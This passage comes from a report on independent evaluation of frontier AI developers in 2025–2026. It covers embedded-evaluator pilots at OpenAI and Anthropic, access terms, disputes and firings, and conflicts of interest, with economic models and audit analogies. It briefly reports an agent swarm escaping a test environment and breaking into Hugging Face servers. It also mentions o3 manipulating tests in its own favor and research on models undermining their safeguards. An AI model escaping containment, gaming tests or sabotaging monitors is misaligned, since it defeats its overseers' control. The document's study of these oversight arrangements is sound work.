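By 2025 evaluators were publishing their own reports, usually after a company review like the one required in OpenAI's contract excerpts. That year OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. OpenAI let outside groups use their own methods to test GPT-5 for deception, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods. It reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Testers had better access than in 2023, but people who read only the system card still relied on OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

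METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further. Each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that could disclose only the non-public facts the companies had approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch.

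That schedule probably makes the permission to publish more reliable. In the earlier example, a developer had good reason to suppress a report that would cost it $50 million by delaying a launch. A critical report that arrives in a month with no launch costs the developer much less, so it has less reason to block publication. But a report on that schedule may come too late to stop a dangerous release.

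### The September pledges

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made one of its own safety researchers METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The incident strengthened the case for letting evaluators see more than finished models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company works. For example, an evaluator can't learn by questioning a model whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses that model.

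On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

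A public pledge has one advantage over a private assurance to METR or Apollo, because everybody knows the company made it. But Altman's pledge was vague, because employees of the same company have very different access. A salesperson, for example, can't open the training logs. A company could therefore give evaluators far less access than they expected and still say it had kept its word.

Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they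 should report it.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team started in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

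About five weeks after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic had an independent nonprofit, METR, inside the company. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised fears that leading companies might soon use AI to build more powerful models without human help, and led some people to call for new regulation.

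The publication of an alarming report is better evidence of Anthropic's good faith than the pledge was. Still, this report probably didn't hurt Anthropic much. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, and the finding supports Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. Anthropic would face a harder test if METR found that the company had broken one of its safety commitments. Nobody can judge after two months whether Anthropic will keep its promise of permanent access.

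### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four partners. They have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine the safeguards that control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
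- METR is looking for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It is also searching for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of the monitors themselves.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.
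- Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the terms at length, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That seems right, since Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI improve its models.

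The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Transluce | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Apollo: four months, with a team of six. METR: a first phase on one training run |
| Access | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Apollo: selected models, training records and monitoring systems. METR: saved versions and records from one run. Goodfire: model internals |
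| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing | METR does not charge developers for evaluations |
| Staff approval | OpenAI must approve each person | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Apollo: OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
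| Unreleased models | Access to at least one, but no published results about internal-only models | Apollo: access to selected unreleased models |
| Employee statements | Its published terms mention no interviews | Apollo: may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Disputes | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's protocols include a dispute procedure |

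OpenAI can influence an assessment by choosing what to show. Transluce will see "select" internal tests, and OpenAI could pick those that reflect best on it. METR's assignment is harder to influence this way because it covers the largest run, so OpenAI can't choose which run METR examines. METR also sets its own priorities within that run.

The public loses more from the restriction on internal-only models. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, including people who have signed no agreement with OpenAI. If Transluce finds that a model used only by OpenAI's staff tries to deceive them, it can tell OpenAI but can't publish the result. OpenAI has a fair reason for the restriction, since published results could show competitors what its next product can do. But OpenAI also controls how long the restriction lasts, because it decides whether and when a model stops being internal-only.

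Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to the committee if other routes fail. Bounty hunters have nothing comparable. The committee is only partly like the diamond dealers' arbitrators, because it oversees OpenAI on the foundation's behalf and the evaluators had no part in choosing its members.

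### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

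Von Arx's point about interviews is important because an evaluator can only request documents it knows or suspects exist. An engineer who has worked on a monitoring system for a year can mention that it stops recording when a certain setting is off, which nobody outside would have thought to ask about. Access to Slack is useful for the same reason.

Transluce doesn't claim to have what Altman promised, and wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, partly because the company's announcement cited the White House Accord but not Altman's stronger promise. But he also thought OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners for valuable work.

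OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. In the model of the Kenyan rose trade, a buyer learns from successive deliveries whether an exporter is reliable. OpenAI can similarly learn during a six-week pilot whether an evaluator keeps secrets, and it risks less than if it opened everything at once. Slack also contains personal and customer information that has little to do with safety. But this was all true on September 12, when Altman made the pledge without mentioning a gradual approach. The plan for a broader Transluce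 assessment in early 2027 fits OpenAI's explanation, although the details aren't final.

### What evaluators may say about their own conditions

An ordinary NDA can cover both confidential information and the fact that a company withheld it. Some evaluators have negotiated the right to disclose that information was withheld, which this report calls reporting on conditions. An evaluator with this right still can't publish a confidential training log, but it can say that it asked for the log, that the developer refused, and that one of its conclusions is weaker as a result. Apollo calls this meta-transparency and describes it as an essential part of its pilot.

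Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the resulting access affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions according to a published standard, AEF-1. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

Apollo's right to publish also covers what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone, which is sensible because the engineer may have misremembered. It can look for records that show the same thing, or ask OpenAI for a formal confirmation, which both sides call an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain what it couldn't conclude as a result.

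Readers can learn from such a report even when it contains no complaint. Suppose they think half of all developers refuse evaluators something important. If evaluators may not mention refusals, a report without complaints leaves that estimate at 50%. If evaluators may mention refusals, and do so four times out of five, a report without complaints lowers the estimate to about 17%. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to grant evaluators this right, because a report without complaints then becomes evidence that the developer cooperated.

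A refusal also becomes more expensive, even if evaluators don't boycott the developer. In the earlier example, an evaluator's credible report was worth $3 million to the developer. Suppose the report would be worth only $1 million if it disclosed that the developer had withheld important records. The developer would then lose $2 million once people read the report, so it would withhold the records only if secrecy were worth more than that. This deters petty refusals, but a developer trying to save a $50 million launch would still refuse.

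The right has other limits. Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing, and they may have trouble judging how much is missing. Disclosing a gap in an evaluation also doesn't fill it. After METR found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR disclosed that it had not evaluated this claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

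The timing of an evaluator's disclosures can matter as much as their content. If an evaluator describes the conditions it worked under only in its final report, the developer can restrict access for months before anyone else finds out, and by then it is too late to repair the assessment. Apollo described its conditions before its final report.

### Apollo's complaint

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

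Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the "initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give Apollo. He was also disappointed by what he described as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety, not just talked about it.

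The two statements may be compatible. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, and Apollo planned one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. Access to one part of one model's training might be a slow start on the training question, if OpenAI meant to add the rest later. But Meinke wrote about the full scope, and training records can't show whether models misbehaved when OpenAI's staff used them. If OpenAI meant to give no further access, Apollo could not answer most of its four questions.

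OpenAI's announcement leaves some room for disagreement, because OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the opening stage and decides which models and data qualify. Even so, the announcement referred to models in the plural, and to monitoring systems as well as training records. Nightingale, which had criticized the pilots from the start, concluded in a memo that Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced, and too little to assess the claims it was supposed to examine.

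Meinke's complaint shows how reporting on conditions can work. Under terms like METR's in 2023, Apollo could have accepted the narrow access or left without explanation, and outsiders would have had to guess why its report covered so little. Instead, journalists and other safety groups could compare Meinke's description with OpenAI's announcement while there was still time to change the access. In the published accounts, Chen objected to the complaint's accuracy and timing but did not accuse Apollo of breaking confidentiality.

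Chen's objection to the timing deserves some sympathy. A company will negotiate less openly if every early offer may appear on social media the next day. An evaluator could also exaggerate a temporary restriction to get more than the company had agreed to. Apollo is therefore risking its reputation too. If OpenAI soon provides everything it announced, and can show that it always planned to, other developers will be more cautious about inviting Apollo in.

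A complaint made after four months would have been nearly useless to Apollo. It had already assigned six people to the work, and it had more influence before its report than after it, because OpenAI still wanted the report to be convincing. OpenAI also has political reasons to want a convincing report. According to Faisal, the company has resisted publicly led oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and that the industry can stay safe by hosting groups like Apollo. A public quarrel with Apollo weakens that argument, and the argument may matter much more to OpenAI than the report itself.

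As of December 5, the two sides were still negotiating. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the complaint will get Apollo better access, or whether OpenAI will avoid Apollo when choosing evaluators for the next phase.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to answer their questions. On October 1, between Altman's pledge and the pilots, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

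The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

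Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter on October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

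Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed, and believed senior people supported the work. He thinks OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Wang's case seems to have had little to do with evaluators. She wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three also denied leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model.

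The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect the researchers' privacy or because the details are sensitive. A company that brings in outside evaluators needs staff who follow the rules on what outsiders may see, or it will stop inviting evaluators. But "clear policies" are hard to reconcile with policies still under development, unless OpenAI and the researchers mean different policies.

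Employees who deal with evaluators have to act without knowing whose account is correct. They are safe as long as they follow procedure if OpenAI is right, but if Korbak is right, they can lose their jobs over conversations they thought were part of their work. A cautious employee will prepare for the worse case. Suppose she would forfeit $2 million in company stock if OpenAI fired her, and she thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator has a 1% chance of getting her fired. Her expected loss from the conversation is $20,000. She gains almost nothing from it, so she may well decide to answer only what she is asked.

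The researchers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They may be right, but they were not neutral observers, and such fear is hard to measure. They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four partners OpenAI announced about six weeks later. Their other worry, that evaluators would get much narrower access, seems more justified after Apollo's complaint, though there is no public evidence that the dismissals caused any narrowing.

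The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the November protocols at least address discussions between employees and evaluators. An employee on Apollo's approved list knows that she is allowed to talk, which should reassure her. But OpenAI also knows who is on the list. If Apollo asks the company to confirm something that only three people on the list could have known, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it.

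Reporting the conditions of an evaluator's access doesn't help much when employees withhold information in interviews. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused an interview, but it may never learn that an engineer kept quiet about a faulty monitor in an interview OpenAI allowed. It could still publish how many employees were on the interview list, how many agreed to talk, and whether an OpenAI manager was in the room.

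## How the need for future access can weaken a tester's findings

An evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to write a gentler report, much as an employee who fears dismissal may tell an evaluator less than she knows. The prospect of future dealings, which gives a developer a reason to keep its promises, also gives the evaluator something to lose by displeasing the developer.

An evaluator can usually soften a report without lying. METR published both of its estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, but an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have put the lower one in the summary and the higher one in an appendix. It could also have skipped the tests most likely to go badly. Outsiders would struggle to prove that either choice was biased.

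Bounty hunters tend to have the opposite bias. They earn more for severe flaws, so they have reason to exaggerate.

### What candor can cost an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million more per assessment with access to a developer's internal models than it would working with public models. With a δ of 0.8, its future access is worth $4 million. Its reputation is worth another $2 million in work that doesn't depend on the developer. If the evaluator finds something damaging, publishing it in full would raise the chance of losing access by 25 percentage points, an expected loss of $1 million. If it softens the finding instead, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it. Exposure would cost it all $6 million, because a developer has no use for an evaluator that nobody believes. The expected loss from softening is therefore $600,000, which is less than the expected loss from publishing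 in full.

Let A be the value of future access, B the value of the evaluator's name elsewhere, q the added chance of losing access and r the chance of exposure. A purely selfish evaluator is candid only if

q × A ≤ r × (A + B)

| Case | Average cost of candor | Average cost of softening | What a selfish evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $600,000 | Softens |
| Longer relationship (δ of 0.9) | $2.25 million | $1.1 million | Softens |
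| Same access, spread evenly over four developers | $250,000 | $600,000 | Publishes in full |
| Four developers that all avoid candid evaluators | $1 million | $600,000 | Softens |
| Exposure twice as likely | $1 million | $1.2 million | Publishes in full |

In the earlier examples, a higher δ made a developer's promises more credible. Here it raises the evaluator's gain from $400,000 to $1.15 million when the evaluator softens its findings.

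OpenAI's pilot with Transluce shows how future access can become a concern while an evaluator is still writing its report. Transluce will probably be finishing its report while it negotiates the terms of the broader assessment planned for early 2027. It can also ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the timing to put pressure on Transluce, and Transluce may well not let the timing affect its findings.

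A developer and an evaluator can trust each other without giving the public any reason to trust the result. The developer wants an evaluator that keeps secrets and treats it fairly, and the evaluator wants a developer that lets it publish. They may get along very well if the evaluator never has bad news to report, but readers want to know whether it would have published bad news. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

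### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an auditor could lose its certification for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, and some auditors were apparently not taking them.

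Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a two-year experiment with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
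- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers also checked some of their audits. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report this falsely.

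The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the experiment than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants under the old system reduces the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

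Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants where the researchers had changed the rules than at plants that had hired it directly. Because better incentives made the same firms more honest, an evaluator can't fully answer doubts about its independence by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. They also argue that checks alone would have done little, because auditors chosen by the plants would still have wanted "a reputation for leniency". Auditors and plants trusted each other under the old system, in that a plant could count on its auditor for a good result and an auditor that provided one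 could count on more work.

The experiment would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditing firms that did much the same job. AI has only a few leading developers, and few evaluators can do each kind of work. SecureBio's biologists couldn't easily replace Apollo's team, for instance. If only two organizations were qualified, a random draw would soon send each of them back to the same developer. Engineers could also repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, whereas a second AI evaluator would need the developer to give it the same access as the first.

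Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. Honest audits might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

A central pool is easier to apply to AI testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, and criticizes the current arrangement, in which companies either test their own systems or choose who does. A pool would protect an evaluator's income, but it would protect the evaluator's access only if developers also had to admit evaluators they hadn't chosen.

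### Credit rating agencies

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, complex investments built from bundles of loans and bonds. The team that monitored these ratings judged more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

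The evaluator's condition predicts Strobl and Xia's result, since a rater with more to lose gains more by being lenient. Griffin and Tang's result suggests a simple precaution, which is to have different people negotiate access and write the conclusions, though in a small evaluator these people may work closely together.

Credit rating agencies have long argued that their reputation matters more to them than any one client. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that argument with a mathematical model of an agency that has no competitors. In the model, concern for its reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of its income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings whenever it can.

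The evaluator's condition gives a similar result. Suppose a selfish evaluator has a 25% chance of losing access if it is candid and a 10% chance of exposure if it isn't. It stays candid only if at least 60% of its reputation's value comes from elsewhere, and in the starting example only a third does. The finding about very good reputations is more troubling for AI, because it means that an evaluator's long record of honesty doesn't guarantee that its next report is honest. Readers who trust the evaluator may also attribute a mistake to bad luck.

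Unlike credit rating agencies, several AI evaluators take no fee from the developers they assess, which helps their independence. But there are few developers, so an evaluator can't lose many, while a large rating agency could do without most of the companies that issue ordinary bonds. An evaluator's mistakes can also be harder to detect. Bond defaults expose bad ratings, and investors can count the defaults, but an evaluator that wrongly calls a rare catastrophe unlikely may look right for years.

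### How evaluators try to stay independent

Refusing payment is the most visible way for testers to protect their independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate. METR and Transluce avoid that by not charging, but they still need access, which other funders cannot supply.

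Philanthropy pays for much of the work instead. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that donations are what make it independent, and Transluce also raises money from donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the donors aren't independent either. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities that fund evaluators, and shows that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

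Bak-Coleman documents connections but no case of a softened report, and the donors' interests differ. A donor with a stake in a developer may prefer reassuring results, whereas a charity set up to prevent an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming ones. An evaluator with both kinds of donor is probably safer than one that depends on only one kind.

A tester that works with several developers has less to lose if one of them withdraws access. METR's spring 2026 report, for example, covered several companies at once. This protection fails if every developer avoids candid testers. But developers are also rivals, and one may welcome an organization that has embarrassed a competitor, as OpenAI welcomed Cathedral.

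Developers are obvious future employers for individual evaluators, so an evaluator may hope for a job at a developer even if the evaluator's organization refuses that developer's money. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, addresses conflicts of this kind in AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The forum published it in December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, a developer must not have organizational or financial control over its evaluator. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and the checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

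In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that this question misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. He gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's November assessment of the company. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its spring report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
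- A former consultant to OpenAI, whom the company credits as a contributor to its system card for GPT-4o, later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated the model.

The scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests from the previous 48 months relevant, and Bak-Coleman says such a time window is standard. Adding a time window to AEF-1 would have almost no downside. Banning former employees from evaluations would have a larger one, because few people have the skills to do this work and someone who built a developer's monitoring tools knows where they fail. Job talks with the developer are harder to defend, since an evaluator could postpone them or leave the team.

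Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers something that the checklist question would have let it omit. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman also quotes, is broader than the question. Staff must write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test can catch conflicts nobody anticipated, but METR applies it to itself.

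Some early users of AEF-1 appear in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions go beyond disclosure. Developers may not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. A consulting firm such as Accenture, which sells services to companies in most industries, may find the rule on other business harder to meet than a nonprofit would. The conditions also include funding that makes evaluators confident they can keep operating after an unflattering report.

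A developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back without breaking any of these rules. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address how developers can use future access to influence current findings, and he seems to be right. A developer may drop an evaluator for being slow or for being honest, and the evaluator may never learn the reason.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded partners, could have become part of OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that year's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* described the talks as about "a possible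 acquisition or partnership". Altman was particularly interested in the work of a Goodfire researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

The reports support the claim that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and the partnership followed in November. Goodfire refused, which counts in its favor. But OpenAI could make another offer, and the prospect of being bought changes the incentives of any evaluator with shareholders. If good relations with a developer raised the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, they would be worth $50 million to the owners, far more than any plausible fee for an evaluation. A nonprofit has no owners who could profit from a sale, although a developer can still hire its staff.

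Goodfire may also have a reason to favor Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, which invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Since Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, these conflicts matter less than they would for METR or Apollo.

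In October, OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and repairs vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. If developers buy many such firms, fewer outside testers will be left, and developers will hesitate to give access to a tester that a competitor owns.

### When a reputation for candor is enough

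Evaluators have a good reply to most of the concern that they will soften findings to keep their access. Their reports are useful only because people believe them, so softening the findings would risk their credibility, which matters more to them than access.

METR's record suggests that a tester can criticize a developer publicly and keep working with it. In 2025, METR said publicly that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI kept working with METR. In October 2026, METR reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the next month OpenAI named it as an embedded partner. Apollo also had close ties to OpenAI before its pilot, including joint research on training meant to prevent models from scheming, according to Apollo Research.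 It still complained in public within three weeks.

These cases show that OpenAI has tolerated criticism of its models, its tools and the access it gave, but none of them involved a finding that would have stopped a major launch. Outsiders also cannot know how many evaluators developers never invited back, or how much evaluators chose to leave out of their reports.

Gujarat's auditors also depended on their reputations, but the plants that hired them wanted leniency, so auditors benefited from being known as lenient. A reputation for candor helps an evaluator only if the people who choose the evaluator want candor, or at least want others to believe the report. AI developers have more reason than the plants did to want a credible report. A plant had to file an audit whether or not anyone believed it, whereas a developer that voluntarily invites an evaluator gains little from a report that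 everyone dismisses. Laws that make audits compulsory could weaken this incentive if developers still choose their auditors.

The reply also depends on how easily others can catch a softened finding. Suppose an evaluator wrongly reports that a new model resists jailbreaks. Thousands of people will try to jailbreak it in the first week, so the chance of exposure might be 60%. In the starting example, softening the finding would cost the evaluator $3.6 million on average, while candor would cost $1 million. If only the developer's staff can use the model, the chance of exposure might be 2%, and softening would cost $120,000 on average.

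If a second evaluator had access to the same internal model, a finding that the first left out would be more likely to come to light. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organizations and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Each would then know that another might report what it had left out.

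## Contract terms and laws that can support reputation

Developers and testers can write more of their promises into contracts, and governments can make some of them legal duties. Both should make testers less dependent on a developer's goodwill. But formal terms can also weaken informal promises. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a good enough formal contract can make every informal promise between two sides impossible to sustain, even one that would have worked perfectly without the contract.

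### How a better contract can weaken trust

In the model, a firm can pay a worker a sales bonus, which a court can check, and a discretionary bonus, which depends on the manager's opinion of the work. Firms want the discretionary bonus because workers can game a sales target. In the working paper of the same title, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) describe how Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992.

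A selfish firm pays the discretionary bonus, b, only if

b ≤ (V − F) / r

V is the firm's expected profit per period while the worker trusts it. F is its profit per period from the best contract that relies only on a court, or zero if such a contract would lose money. The discount rate, r, serves the same purpose as δ did earlier. Better measurement raises V, which makes the bonus more credible. But it can raise F by more, because a firm that has broken its word can then still earn a good profit without the worker's trust.

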